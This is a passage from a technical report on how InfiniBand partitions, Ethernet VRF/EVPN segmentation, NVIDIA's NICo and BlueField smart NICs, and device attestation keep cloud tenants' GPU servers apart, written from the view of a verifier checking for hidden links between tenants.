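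The single-bit problem can also arise by accident. NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) is software for running InfiniBand networks and includes a subnet manager. According to *Partitioning*, a chapter in the UFM manual, UFM makes every card a full member of the default partition unless the operator changes this. With that setting, all four hosts hold 0xFFFF and can communicate with each other, no matter how carefully the operator assigned 0x8101 and 0x8102.

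### How the subnet manager fills the tables

The operator doesn't write keys into cards directly. It gives the subnet manager a text file that lists each partition's members by GUID, the 64-bit identifier of a card or port. With shortened GUIDs, the file for the four hosts could look like this:

```
Default=0x7fff : ALL=limited, SELF=full ;
TenantA=0x0101, defmember=full : 0xa1, 0xa2 ;
TenantB=0x0102, defmember=full : 0xb1, 0xb2 ;
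```

SELF is the subnet manager's own port. The manager explores the network, finds the port that reports GUID 0xa1 and writes 0x7FFF and 0x8101 into that port's table. According to a design note for OpenSM, a widely used subnet manager, the switch port next to a server should get the same keys as the server. The manager then checks that the devices accepted the settings and tries again if they didn't.

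An operator can join the two tenants just by adding 0xa1 to the last line. It could also give both partitions the same number, in which case the manager merges the two definitions into one partition and keeps only the first name. Different names in the file therefore don't prove that the tenants are separate. UFM generates the main file, but the operator can add partitions through a second file that UFM merges into it, so an auditor would have to read both.

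If the partition configuration file is missing or unreadable, OpenSM makes every port a full member of the default partition, so all ports can communicate with each other. This default is sensible for a laboratory with one owner but bad for a cloud, where tenants need to be kept separate.

### Can a tenant fake a GUID?

The subnet manager gets a card's GUID by querying the card. A tenant who could change the GUID that a card reports might be able to claim another card's place in a partition.

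NVIDIA and Oracle disagree about how easy it is to spoof a GUID. NVIDIA's blog post *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes GUIDs as hard-coded and spoofing as "nearly impossible". While preparing its GB200 clusters, Oracle found that anyone with root access to a card can change its GUID. NVIDIA's own security guide is closer to Oracle's view. It says that devices store their GUIDs in flash memory, and that the subnet manager shouldn't rely on what a card reports if the operator doesn't trust that card. Such a card could even identify itself as a switch.

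The finding by Oracle's engineers seems more credible than the blog post. They studied the relevant case, a bare-metal tenant with full control of the server, and their finding is awkward for a company that sells such servers.

The subnet manager detects when two cards report the same GUID, but it can't determine which is genuine. Oracle points out that the subnet manager would disable both cards, and an innocent customer would lose its connection.

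The better defence is a fixed topology file, which lists every cable in the network. Each line gives a switch and port number, the GUID and port that should be at the other end, the type of device and whether the link should be active. If the wrong GUID appears on a port, the subnet manager disables that port and leaves the genuine card alone. The blog post mentions this file right after its claim about spoofing, and the claim is much easier to defend for a network that uses one.

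The file's reliability depends on how the operator makes it. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook*, a set of setup instructions, shows how UFM can generate one with a network diagnostic tool. A file made that way presumably records whatever GUIDs the cards report at the time, including any that were already faked. Oracle instead starts from GUIDs that it collected in the factory.

The file ties each GUID to one switch port, so it also works when tenant B willingly lends its GUID to tenant A. It doesn't protect against the operator, who writes the file.

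### Protecting the subnet manager

A tenant might also try to impersonate the subnet manager and rewrite the tables. The first defence is the management key, or M_Key, a 64-bit number that the subnet manager gives to each device. A device rejects requests to change its settings unless they contain the key.

The operator can choose how strictly the device enforces the M_Key. At the weakest level, anyone can read a port's settings, including the M_Key itself. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends a level at which the device obeys no command without the key. NVIDIA also recommends giving every port a different key and replacing the keys every 24 hours. The software allows replacement as often as every 10 minutes.

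M_Key protection can lapse if the subnet manager fails. When a device receives a wrong key, it reports this to the manager and waits. If the manager doesn't answer within a set time (60 seconds in the recommended configuration), the device stops requiring the key so that another manager can take over. A tenant might exploit this while the real manager is down.

A firewall in the network card's firmware closes that gap by blocking subnet management packets between the server's own software and the network. A further setting, which NVIDIA calls Secure Host, prevents a tenant with root access from turning the firewall off.

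When tenants want to communicate with each other, the firewall probably matters more than the M_Key. The M_Key stops one server from reconfiguring another, but two cooperating servers could still send each other management packets, which partitions don't restrict. NVIDIA lists the firewall among its additional protections, for use "only when relevant", so a verifier shouldn't assume it is on.

The firewall and the card's P_Key check both depend on firmware, so they hold against a tenant only on cards that, like Oracle's, refuse unsigned versions. (Showing an outsider which firmware a card is running requires attestation.)

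Two other settings restrict rival subnet managers. An active manager hands over control only to one that has a shared secret, the SM_Key, and the operator can also list the GUIDs allowed to run a manager.

Tenants have legitimate reasons to send the manager some messages, such as requests for a route. A tenant could try to overwhelm the manager with these requests, so operators limit their rate. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* lists a UFM tool for this, the MAD Limiter, named after the management datagrams (MADs) that carry the requests. UFM also has a stricter mode for requests from untrusted servers, which is off by default.

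None of these defences limits the operator, who holds the keys and writes the lists of GUIDs.

### How Oracle puts the pieces together

Oracle's GB200 clusters are the most fully described example of these defences in a commercial cloud. Oracle reports that it found little public guidance on securing InfiniBand against bare-metal tenants. It worked with its hardware vendor on undocumented details, joined the industry body that publishes the InfiniBand specifications and tested the controls in its own lab.

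While testing each rack in the factory, staff collect the GUIDs of its switches and servers, and Oracle stores them in its inventory. Once the rack is in a data center, Oracle's software combines these GUIDs with the planned cabling to produce the topology file. The subnet manager disables any link that doesn't match this file. Oracle's software also updates the file when staff replace a faulty part.

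Before a customer gets a server, Oracle turns on the management-packet firewall and locks it with a private key that the customer doesn't have. The server's cards are limited members of the default partition, so they can reach the subnet manager but not other customers.

The cards are full members of the customer's own partition. The cards check each packet's key, and Oracle's switches also check it when the packet arrives and when it leaves. If a switch drops a packet because of a wrong key, it notifies the subnet manager, and Oracle can investigate.

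In Oracle's network, every switch and card has its own management key, and the subnet manager replaces all of them daily. Oracle claims that most InfiniBand operators use a single management key for the whole network, in which case one leaked key would expose every device. Oracle's subnet manager runs at the highest priority, so another subnet manager can't outrank it. Requests for sensitive information, such as other cards' GUIDs, need a separate key. Rate limits apply to each server and to the whole network.

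Oracle's software regularly compares its records of who rents what with the partitions in the subnet manager. This should catch accidental differences, such as a card left in a previous customer's partition.

This looks thorough against a dishonest tenant acting alone, although it is Oracle's description of its own product and includes no test results. The alerts are much less useful if the operator is helping the tenants. Switches report the packets they drop, and they don't drop traffic between two tenants that the operator has put in the same partition.

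The factory list may interest a verifier most because it was made before any tenant rented the machines. An inspector with an independent copy could compare it with the cards found in the hall.

### NVIDIA's security profiles

Oracle had to work out many of these settings for itself. NVIDIA has since tried to make them easier to apply. It added a bare-metal cloud mode in UFM 6.21, and in June 2026 it announced three security profiles that an administrator can choose with one click.

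The General profile is for single-tenant networks and keeps the basic settings. Bare Metal Cloud turns on P_Key isolation between tenants. Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds random keys for all types of management traffic, a list of permitted GUIDs, stricter handling of requests to the subnet manager, and rate limits. NVIDIA expects the profiles to cut setup time from hours or days to minutes.

Its description of the strictest profile doesn't include the fixed topology file or the firewall on the cards. An operator who wants the same protections Oracle has would apparently have to set both up. The list of permitted GUIDs can't fully replace the topology file, because a copied GUID would also be on the list.

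UFM can also produce a "Security Health Score" by checking its own configuration files, those of the subnet manager, and the partition settings for errors and warnings, according to NVIDIA's *Security Tab*. This would help an honest operator find mistakes. But the score measures how well the network follows NVIDIA's recommendations, and two tenants in one partition don't necessarily violate any of them, since the same partition could serve a single company that had rented all of those servers.

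### How NICo assigns partitions

An operator also needs software that decides which servers belong in which partition. NVIDIA's version is NVIDIA Infra Controller, or NICo, which manages bare-metal servers for a cloud. NVIDIA describes the process as follows:

1. A tenant asks for a new partition, and NICo gives it a free P_Key from a range that the operator has set aside. The runbook's sample range runs from 256 to 2303, which is enough for 2,048 partitions and includes the example's 0x0101 and 0x0102.
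2. The tenant assigns each of its servers' InfiniBand ports to one partition. NICo checks that the partition exists and belongs to that tenant.
3. A monitoring program compares these assignments with the actual partitions in UFM, by default every 60 seconds. It tells UFM to add any missing GUIDs and remove any that shouldn't be there.
4. On its next pass, the program confirms the change, and NICo can mark the server as ready.
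5. When the tenant gives the server back, the program removes its GUIDs. NICo won't rent the server to anyone else until this is done.

NICo lets operators connect two separate Ethernet networks by "peering" them, but it has no such feature for InfiniBand, where the only way to connect two servers is to put them in the same partition. This helps a verifier, who has one kind of evidence to look for.

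The ownership check in step 2 stops tenant A from joining tenant B's partition. It can't separate two companies that rent their servers through one account, because NICo treats them as one tenant.

An operator can bypass NICo by editing partitions directly in UFM. The monitor would reverse such an edit on its next pass, but a minute is long enough to transfer a large model. The monitor removes GUIDs only from partitions in the ranges that NICo manages, so it wouldn't remove A1 and B1 from a partition that the operator created outside those ranges.

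Whoever can log in to UFM therefore controls the partitions. NICo can log in with a certificate or an access token for the administrator account, and the token in the runbook's sample output is valid for ten years.

### Is the separation cryptographic?

In its announcement of the security profiles, NVIDIA wrote that tenants on a shared network are "cryptographically and logically separated at the hardware level". Its security guide contradicts this, stating that InfiniBand keys serve only as access tokens and play no part in cryptographic operations. In its earlier blog post playing down GUID spoofing, NVIDIA also wrote that the keys don't encrypt anything.

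An InfiniBand partition key (P_Key) is a short number in a packet header. It separates tenants because switches and network cards drop packets with the wrong number. It would make a very poor secret because there are only 32,768 possible partitions. The M_Key is secret, but a device only compares it with a stored value and doesn't use it to encrypt data. The word *secured* in a profile's name refers to these comparisons. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) proposes a way to encrypt RDMA traffic because RDMA has no built-in encryption.

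An attestation that tenants are separated has to rely on the P_Key tables and the devices that enforce them, because the traffic itself contains no proof of separation.

Encryption alone wouldn't stop two tenants from sharing data. It protects a tenant from eavesdroppers, but one tenant can give the other its encryption key. Tenants can also exchange InfiniBand's memory keys, which a server needs to write into another server's memory. According to NVIDIA's guide, even root access can't disable the check on these keys, but tenants who have exchanged keys don't need to disable it.

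### What security researchers have found

Academic work on RDMA mostly concerns tenants who attack each other. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) studied RDMA over both Ethernet and native InfiniBand. It found that a receiving card has only weak means of confirming who sent a packet, and that an ordinary user could insert packets into someone else's connection from the same machine. It also demonstrated attacks on network storage systems that let a user access data without permission. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents a customisable RDMA system for smart NICs, cites earlier research that found the protocol's memory keys and packet numbers don't reliably prevent hijacking.

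These weaknesses are serious, but they don't show that a packet can cross from one partition to another. Taranov and colleagues assume that the attacker either shares a network card with the victim or can already send packets to it. On a bare-metal server, a tenant doesn't share its cards with anyone, and a working partition stops packets from other tenants.

Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Noisy Neighbor*, examined a different failure, in which one customer slows another's network traffic. They ran several customers' software on one server with a shared BlueField-3 card, NVIDIA's smart NIC, using RDMA over Ethernet. One customer could overload the card and reduce a neighbour's bandwidth from 26.61 to 1.64 Gbit/s, but this doesn't give either customer access to the other's data.

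Weak authentication limits what a verifier can use as evidence. If packets don't reliably show who sent them, a traffic log sorted by sender could be wrong, and two tenants with root access would be well placed to falsify it. The P_Key tables are harder for them to falsify, at least where the switches hold a copy.

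## How do Ethernet segmentation and smart NICs separate tenants?

InfiniBand hardware drops any packet whose key isn't in its tables, whereas a modern Ethernet cloud relies more on missing routes. If tenant A's server sends a packet to tenant B's, the first switch or smart NIC to handle it has no route to that address and drops it. A smart NIC is a network card with its own processor, which the operator controls. Front-end networks commonly work this way, so these mechanisms matter to a verifier even in a cloud that uses InfiniBand for training traffic.

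### VLANs, VRFs and overlays

The oldest way to divide an Ethernet network is the virtual local area network, or VLAN. The operator gives each switch port a VLAN number, and the switch delivers traffic only between ports with the same number. Between switches, each packet carries a tag containing this 12-bit number. The standard reserves two of the 4,096 possible numbers, which leaves 4,094 VLANs. On an ordinary server port, the switch assigns the tag, so the tenant can't pick another VLAN. The operator can move a server into another tenant's VLAN by changing the VLAN number on its switch port.

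VLANs don't stop a router from passing packets between tenants. IP Infusion's *Multi-tenant EVPN-VXLAN fabrics for hosting and GPU clouds*, a switch vendor's guide, explains that a VLAN alone separates only local delivery, while all tenants still share one routing table. A VRF (virtual routing and forwarding instance) fixes this by giving each tenant its own routing table inside the same device. The operator assigns each port to a VRF, and the device looks up a packet's destination only in the table for the port where the packet arrived.

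A VRF exists inside one device, but a tenant's servers may plug into hundreds of switches. VXLAN (Virtual Extensible LAN) links the tenant's VRF tables across those switches. A switch wraps the tenant's packet in an outer packet addressed to the switch nearest the destination. The receiving switch selects the tenant's table using a 24-bit number in the wrapper, called the VXLAN network identifier (VNI), which has about 16.8 million possible values. Engineers call the wrapped tenant traffic the overlay and the physical network beneath it the underlay.

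The switches exchange routes through Ethernet VPN (EVPN), which uses BGP, the protocol that internet providers use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Each switch announces the addresses behind it and attaches a tag called a route target. Every VRF has a list of route targets to import, and the switch adds a route to the tenant's table only if the route's tag is on that list. A route target resembles a partition key, but it labels routes rather than packets, and the switch checks it while building the table.

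### Following a packet

Suppose tenants A and B each rent two servers. The numbers below are adapted from the worked example in Juniper's *GPU Backend Fabric with EVPN/VXLAN type 5, IPv6 Link-Local (RFC 5549) underlay*.

| Server | Address | Switch | VNI | Route target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10.200.0.1 | 1 | 20001 | 20001:1 |
| A2 | 10.200.1.1 | 9 | 20001 | 20001:1 |
| B1 | 10.200.0.17 | 1 | 20002 | 20002:1 |
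| B2 | 10.200.1.17 | 9 | 20002 | 20002:1 |

Before any tenant traffic flows, switch 9 announces A2's address with the route target 20001:1. Spine switches, which connect the server-facing "leaf" switches to each other, pass the announcement to switch 1. Tenant A's VRF table on switch 1 imports 20001:1, so the route is added there but not to tenant B's VRF table, which imports only 20002:1.

A packet from A1 to A2 then travels like this:

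1. A1 sends an ordinary packet to 10.200.1.1. It contains no tenant number.
2. The packet arrives at switch 1 on a port in tenant A's VRF, so the switch searches tenant A's table and finds the route.
3. Switch 1 wraps the packet, writes VNI 20001 on the wrapper and addresses it to switch 9. The wrapper adds 50 bytes.
4. A spine switch forwards the packet by its outer address. It needs no tenant tables for this.
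5. Switch 9 removes the wrapper, uses the VNI to choose tenant A's table and sends the packet to A2.

A1 and B1 plug into neighbouring ports on Switch 1, but the switch does not deliver packets from A1 to B1. It looks up routes for A1's packets only in tenant A's table, and the route to B1 is in tenant B's.

A1 could try to make its own wrapper with tenant B's VNI and address it to switch 9. That should fail too, because the switches' addresses are in the underlay's routing table, not in tenant A's. The protection weakens if the operator gives tenant A a route into the underlay.

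### How one route joins two tenants

Switch 1 already receives B2's route from the spine switches but leaves it out of tenant A's table. If the operator adds 20002:1 to the import list of tenant A's VRF, switch 1 installs the route and A1 can send packets to B2. For B2 to reply, the operator must also add 20001:1 to tenant B's import list on switch 9. An ordinary RDMA connection needs both changes because the receiver acknowledges the data it gets. But a verifier should count even a one-way route as a connection, because a handover needs only a one-way transfer, and software can send a file without acknowledgements if it adds enough redundant data.

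The operator can also join the tenants without changing tenant B's import lists. If switch 1 announces A1's address with both route targets, every VRF of tenant B installs the route. A verifier therefore has to check what each VRF exports as well as what it imports.

Both lists together still aren't enough, because the routes come from other devices. A device that exchanges routes could announce B2's address with tenant A's route target and tenant B's VNI, and switch 1 would accept that route without any change to its settings.

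NVIDIA's *VPC Network Virtualization*, part of the manual for its cloud controller NICo, describes a harmless use of the same technique. To give a tenant internet access, the network can announce a default route (used when no other route matches) with that tenant's own route target. The route then enters the tenant's routing table automatically. A verifier therefore needs to see both the routing table a device is using and the settings that produced it.

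### Enforcement in the switches

Juniper's *AI Data Center Multitenancy with EVPN/VXLAN* (2025) describes a design that the network equipment maker tested with NVIDIA and AMD GPU servers. Only the leaf switches separate tenants, so a tenant with root access to its server can't change the tables that control this, but the operator's network administrators can.

Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* compares two designs for separating tenants. The recommended design relies on routing alone. In it, each tenant has one VRF on each leaf switch connected to its GPUs and one VNI across the network, and the server links use no VLANs. The other design puts each server link in its own VLAN, uses eight VNIs per tenant and adds a second type of table for local delivery. It is more flexible for mixed workloads, but an auditor has more settings to check.

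Operators can use either version to rent out whole servers or individual GPUs. Each GPU has its own network port, so two GPUs in one server can be in different tenants' VRFs. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* says that putting the ports in different VRFs is enough to separate tenants across the network when each tenant has whole servers. When tenants share a server, the switches have no control over what happens inside it. Cisco notes that network segmentation can't fix a server that lets a workload use the wrong GPU or network card. A verifier should probably insist on whole-server rentals.

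Cisco also notes that the network can identify a tenant but not a training job. It is developing segmentation by job, which is not yet a product. The VXLAN wrapper would carry a job number, and the switches would allow RDMA traffic only between machines working on the same job. This could help a regulator when one tenant declares several separate training runs. But the number would come from the job-scheduling software, which the tenant runs in some clouds. Such a tenant could combine two runs by submitting them as one job.

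### Oracle's admission check

On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, a server can't use the back-end network until it passes an 802.1X check, a standard way for a switch to authenticate a device before opening a port to it. Oracle's control software assigns the server to a cluster, and that assignment determines how the switch port is set up.

With 802.1X, an Ethernet switch can reject an unknown server before that server sends any training traffic. After admitting a server, the network keeps tenants separate without relying on their software. InfiniBand has no such admission step, which is one reason Oracle needed a fixed list of cables and GUIDs for its newer clusters.

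The check identifies the server on a port, but a verifier wants to know which other servers it can reach. If Oracle's software assigned two tenants' servers to the same cluster, each server would pass the check under its own identity, and the switches would let them communicate. A verifier should therefore audit the cluster assignment and the port settings that follow from it.

### Moving the tables onto a smart NIC

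An operator can also put the tenant's routing tables inside the tenant's server, on a card that the tenant doesn't control. NVIDIA's BlueField, which NVIDIA calls a DPU, is a smart NIC of this kind. It has its own processor cores and operating system. The server uses it like a normal network card, but the operator's software on the card controls where each packet may go. Root access to the server doesn't give the tenant access to that software.

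NICo installs the card's operating system and firmware. It gives each tenant one or more virtual private clouds (VPCs), which are private networks on shared equipment. The card has a VRF for each VPC that its server uses. Packets travel much as they do in Juniper's design, except that the cards wrap and unwrap them. According to NVIDIA's *FAQs*, NICo does not change the switches, which only have to carry the traffic and exchange routes.

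Every 30 seconds, the card requests its configuration from NICo, which assembles it from its own database and the operator's settings. NICo marks a new server as ready only after the card confirms that it has applied the configuration.

If nobody is renting a server, or NICo is preparing or repairing it, the card puts its connections in a separate administrative VRF. If NICo doesn't recognise the server, the card disconnects it from every overlay. When a rental ends, NVIDIA has NICo delay termination until the card confirms that the server has left the tenant's networks, or until NICo has flagged the server to prevent anyone else from renting it.

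This is a sensible protection against leftover access, but NICo also uses the administrative VRF for a card on a rented server if the tenant has configured no connections on that card. NVIDIA says that a server there can't exchange traffic with any tenant's machine, but also that the administrative network works like any other VPC. A verifier should test this case by having two tenants each leave a card unconfigured and check whether the cards can reach each other.

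The rule doesn't restrict the operator, who supplies the configuration. Administrators can also log in to a card directly to investigate faults, and someone with that access could presumably alter the card's tables.

The larger limitation is that NICo's smart NIC isolation covers only the front-end network. As of October 2026, the *FAQs* list isolation for Ethernet back-end networks, enforced by a separate network card's firmware, as part of a future release. An operator with an Ethernet back-end still needs the switches or some other system to keep tenants apart there.

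The front-end network also matters because it is no longer slow. A BlueField-3 card has a 400 Gbit/s connection, which is fast enough even for an exchange at every training step in the 100-billion-parameter example. If the operator joins the tenants' VPCs, they may be able to train together over the front-end network even when the back-end network is perfectly partitioned.

### Settings that open a tenant's network

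In NICo, a routing profile determines which outside routes a VPC accepts and which of its own routes it shares. The operator writes the profiles in a configuration file. Tenants can choose among them, but NVIDIA's *VPC Routing Profiles* says NICo rejects a profile with broader access than the tenant's own.

One sample profile attaches the route target 11414:50500 to the routes of every VPC that uses the profile, and also imports that target. Under standard EVPN rules, those VPCs would import each other's routes, even if they belong to different tenants. NVIDIA presents the sample as a way to get an internet route, and NICo has separate filters that may block traffic between the VPCs. Still, an auditor who finds these lines in a working cloud should ask what stops the tenants from reaching each other.

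A profile can also make the card "leak" routes, meaning that it copies them between a tenant's VRF and the underlay without using route targets. The operator can leak the underlay's default route into the tenant's table, or the tenant's addresses into the underlay. NVIDIA advises against leaking the default route where tenants must stay isolated from the underlay.

If the operator turns on both leaks for tenants A and B, the tenants may have a path between them without peering or a shared route target. A1's card has no specific route to B1, so it sends the traffic along the default route into the underlay, which has a route to B1.

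NICo can close this path with null routes, which discard any packet for the addresses they cover. Devices prefer the most specific route, so a null route for the site's tenant addresses takes precedence over a default route. But if the operator writes a null route that covers every address, it is no more specific than the leaked default route, and devices use the leaked route instead. NVIDIA's *VPC Peering* warns that this combination is unsupported, though NICo accepts it.

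Tenants can influence one type of route leak. A tenant's server announces its own addresses to the card over BGP. If the operator enables `tenant_leak_communities_accepted`, the tenant can tag an announcement so that the card copies the route into the underlay, which changes routes outside the tenant's own VPC. NVIDIA intends this setting for advanced uses, such as tenants who bring their own internet addresses.

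### Can two tenants peer their networks?

Peering is the official way to connect two VPCs, and it works in both directions. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* lists it among the tasks that tenants do for themselves, so two tenants might be able to join their networks without the operator.

According to NVIDIA's *Create VPC peering*, a tenant's administrator can peer only VPCs that belong to that tenant. Only the cloud provider's administrator can connect VPCs of different tenants, and NICo marks the result as a multi-tenant peering. A verifier could ask for every peering with that mark, though the list would be reliable only if the operator is honest.

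But an honest operator may see no reason to refuse a request to connect two tenants. NVIDIA tells operators to confirm that both owners approve before creating a connection, and tenants who want to train together would approve. A regulator would have to instruct the operator to refuse such requests or report them.

A peering disappears from NICo's list once NICo has finished deleting it, so an auditor who sees only the current list cannot see connections deleted before the audit. The operator would need to keep a history of peerings, which a dishonest operator could edit.

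During deletion, NICo keeps the peering on the list until each affected card confirms that it has stopped allowing the connection, so an offline card can delay the process indefinitely. NVIDIA warns administrators not to force-delete a machine just to end the wait, because removing database records doesn't prove that the card has closed the connection. The database records what the operator requested, so a verifier needs evidence from the card itself to know what it is enforcing.

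### BlueField Astra

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra, which extends the smart NIC's control to the back-end network. It is part of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-scale GPU system. NVIDIA says that one card, the BlueField-4, now controls all network traffic into and out of a compute node for the first time. (This doesn't include NVLink, which NVIDIA treats as a separate network.)

In earlier systems, the BlueField card on a bare-metal server handled the front-end network, but software on the server configured the back-end network cards, and a tenant with root access could control that software. Astra connects the BlueField-4 directly to each of the server's ConnectX-9 back-end cards. The operator sends its rules to the BlueField-4 over a separate management connection, and the BlueField-4 installs them in the ConnectX-9 cards. The tenant can send data through those cards but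 can't reconfigure them.

The training traffic doesn't pass through the BlueField-4. According to a later NVIDIA post, each compute tray has 800 Gbit/s of front-end bandwidth through the BlueField-4 and four back-end connections of 1.6 Tbit/s each. The back-end total of 6.4 Tbit/s is eight times what the BlueField-4's port can carry, so the ConnectX-9 cards have to enforce the rules themselves.

Astra could make a verifier's job easier, because one controller manages the settings for both networks under one policy. NVIDIA also promises clearer audit trails, since the policies are on the card rather than the server. These claims come from NVIDIA's product announcements, which include no independent tests. An operator who wants to join two tenants can also use that one controller to open both networks.

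### Amazon and Microsoft

Some large clouds design their own cards. Amazon Web Services runs its VPC networking on Nitro cards, outside the customer's operating system, on both bare-metal servers and virtual machines. Microsoft's Azure Boost also moves networking work onto dedicated hardware. On the back-end network, which carries training traffic, Amazon's GPU servers also use Nitro cards, while many of Microsoft's large GPU clusters use InfiniBand and therefore partition keys.

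Both companies let customers peer private networks across accounts if both sides agree, whereas NICo requires the operator to approve each connection. On either company's cloud, two tenants can therefore create a path between their machines even if the operator is honest.

Amazon and Microsoft design the smart NICs used in their own clouds, so a verifier who suspects the operator has to suspect the hardware maker too. If an operator buys BlueField cards instead, it relies on NVIDIA to vouch for them, and the verifier can trust the card without trusting the operator.

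### Where the deciding settings are

| Mechanism | Deciding state | Who can change it | A small change that joins two tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand P_Keys | Key tables in network cards and, if enabled, switches | Operator, through the subnet manager | Add one GUID to a partition |
| VLAN | Port numbers in switches | Operator | Change one port's VLAN |
| Juniper's VRFs | Routing tables and import and export lists in leaf switches | Operator; devices that announce routes | Import another tenant's route target |
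| Oracle's Ethernet clusters | Switch port settings, based on cluster assignments | Operator | Assign two tenants' servers to one cluster |
| NICo with BlueField | Routing tables on the card, with settings from NICo | Operator; tenants within their own account; devices that announce routes | Create one multi-tenant peering |
| BlueField Astra | Rules in ConnectX-9 cards, installed by BlueField-4 | Operator | Change the shared policy |
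| AWS Nitro | VPC rules on Amazon's cards | Operator; tenants, for peerings | Agree on a peering between two accounts |

The mechanisms also differ in how many devices a verifier would have to examine. Juniper calculates that a cluster of 16,000 GPUs needs 32 blocks of up to 64 servers, each with eight leaf switches, for a total of 256 switches. If every block were full and each server had one smart NIC, the cluster would have 2,048 cards.

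Collecting evidence from switches is therefore cheaper, and switches are outside the tenants' servers. But a leaf switch may hold the routing tables of many tenants, so its full report could reveal the network arrangements of customers unrelated to the inquiry. A smart NIC's report would mostly concern the tenant renting the server it is installed in, so an operator may find it easier to share with a foreign inspector.

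## What can network hardware attest today?

Many network cards and switches can already sign reports about themselves. The reports that NVIDIA documents cover firmware and boot settings, but its published tables have no entries for partition keys, VLANs or a tenant's routes. A verifier can therefore use these reports to confirm that a card is genuine and runs known firmware, but not to tell which partition it is in.

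NVIDIA offers such reports for its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, its BlueField-3 smart NIC and the switch chip for sixth-generation NVLink. It tells customers that attestation assures them that devices are not misconfigured. This claim is fair if "misconfigured" refers to a device's own firmware settings, but the tables don't support it for the network settings that separate tenants.

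### How a card reports on itself

The cards use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF for checking the parts inside a computer. The party asking is usually the server's baseboard management controller. NVIDIA lists most of the messages in its release notes for an early ConnectX-7 firmware. A full exchange goes like this:

1. GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS settle which version of the protocol and which hash and signature methods the two sides will use.
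2. GET_DIGESTS fetches hashes of the card's certificate chains, so the controller needn't download a chain that it already has.
3. GET_CERTIFICATE fetches a chain.
4. CHALLENGE sends a nonce, and the card signs it to prove that it holds the private key matching the certificate.
5. GET_MEASUREMENTS sends another nonce, and the card returns its measurements with a signature that covers the nonce too.

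In that early firmware, the last two messages didn't work yet, and the card returned a not-ready response. It could present a certificate but couldn't prove that the certificate was its own. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* lists signed measurements from firmware version 28.38 onwards, so a verifier can't assume that every ConnectX-7 in a hall can produce them.

A remote verifier normally gets a device's measurements through an intermediary instead of exchanging SPDM messages with the device directly. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how this works for the switch tray of a GB200 rack. The verifier logs in to the management controller and sends it a nonce, and the controller collects the signed measurements and returns them. The operator can refuse the login, but it can't alter a report without invalidating the signature.

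In one of NVIDIA's attestation tools, the nonce is optional, and the controller generates one if the user doesn't supply it. This is convenient for an administrator, but a regulator who relied on the controller's nonce couldn't tell a new report from an old one being replayed.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

The signature would be worthless if altered firmware could produce it as well. NVIDIA's cards address this with DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a method from the Trusted Computing Group that ties a device's keys to the code it boots. In the general scheme, the chip starts with a built-in secret. Each stage of the boot process then computes a secret for the next stage before handing over control:

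next secret = F(current secret, hash of the next stage's code)

F is a one-way function, so a later stage can't recover an earlier secret. Changing one stage's code changes its hash, which changes all the later secrets and the keys made from them. The altered firmware can still sign things, but not with the approved version's key.

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a six-level certificate chain for the BlueField-3 card. The card's software image contains the top three levels, L1 to L3. NVIDIA writes L4 to write-protected memory during production. The card creates L5 and L6 each time it boots and keeps them in memory that empties when the power goes off. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable piece of firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The card signs the measurements with the private key for L6.

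NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same six levels. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates*, the ConnectX-7 creates one more certificate, L7, at boot and signs with that certificate's key.

All these cards keep NVIDIA's certificate chain in slot 0 and have other slots for chains that customers install. A verifier should request the chain in slot 0, because relying on a chain that the operator installed would mean trusting the operator.

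Changing the card's P_Key table does not change these keys and certificates, because the subnet manager writes the table after the card has booted.

### What a ConnectX-9 signs

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* lists 51 numbered entries, of which 31 are reserved and empty. The other 20 sort as follows.

| Index | What the entry contains | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the table's format | Format |
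| 2 | Hash of the security controller's firmware | Firmware |
| 3, 4 | Hashes of the equipment maker's firmware configuration, for the platform and the network part | Fixed configuration |
| 5, 6 | Hashes of NVIDIA's firmware configuration, for the same two parts | Fixed configuration |
| 7, 8 | Firmware version numbers | Firmware |
| 9, 10 | Firmware security version numbers | Firmware |
| 11 | Hash of the network firmware | Firmware |
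| 12, 13 | Hashes of the hardware configuration, one of them specific to the individual card | Fixed configuration |
| 14 | Whether anyone has used debug tokens | Live state |
| 15, 16 | The hashes that also appear in certificates L5 and L6 | Firmware |
| 17 | Maker and model | Device type |
| 18 | Lowest security versions of the firmware | Fixed configuration |
| 50 | Details of the debug token configuration | Live state |
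| 51 | Maker and model in a second format | Device type |

The hashes let a verifier recognise an exact firmware version. Old firmware can be genuine and still contain a known flaw, so makers raise the security version number when they fix a serious flaw. A verifier can then reject any report with a lower number.

Only the debug entries describe events that happen while the card is running. A debug token is a permission that unlocks functions for engineers. NVIDIA lists one type for customer support, one for debug firmware and one abbreviated as FRC. Index 14 has two bits for each type. One is set if anybody has applied the token since the last reset, and the other is set while the token is in use. If only the first bit is set, somebody used the token and then removed it. This record is more informative than a snapshot, but the operator can clear it by resetting the card.

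The debug entries also show that these cards can put changing information into a signed report. NVIDIA does this for debugging but not for partitions, presumably because its customers worry much more about tampered cards than about cards in the wrong partition.

### Could a configuration hash cover the P_Key table?

Only the four "firmware configuration" hashes, indexes 3 to 6, could plausibly cover a card's P_Key table. NVIDIA doesn't list the settings that go into them, and the table is arguably part of the card's configuration.

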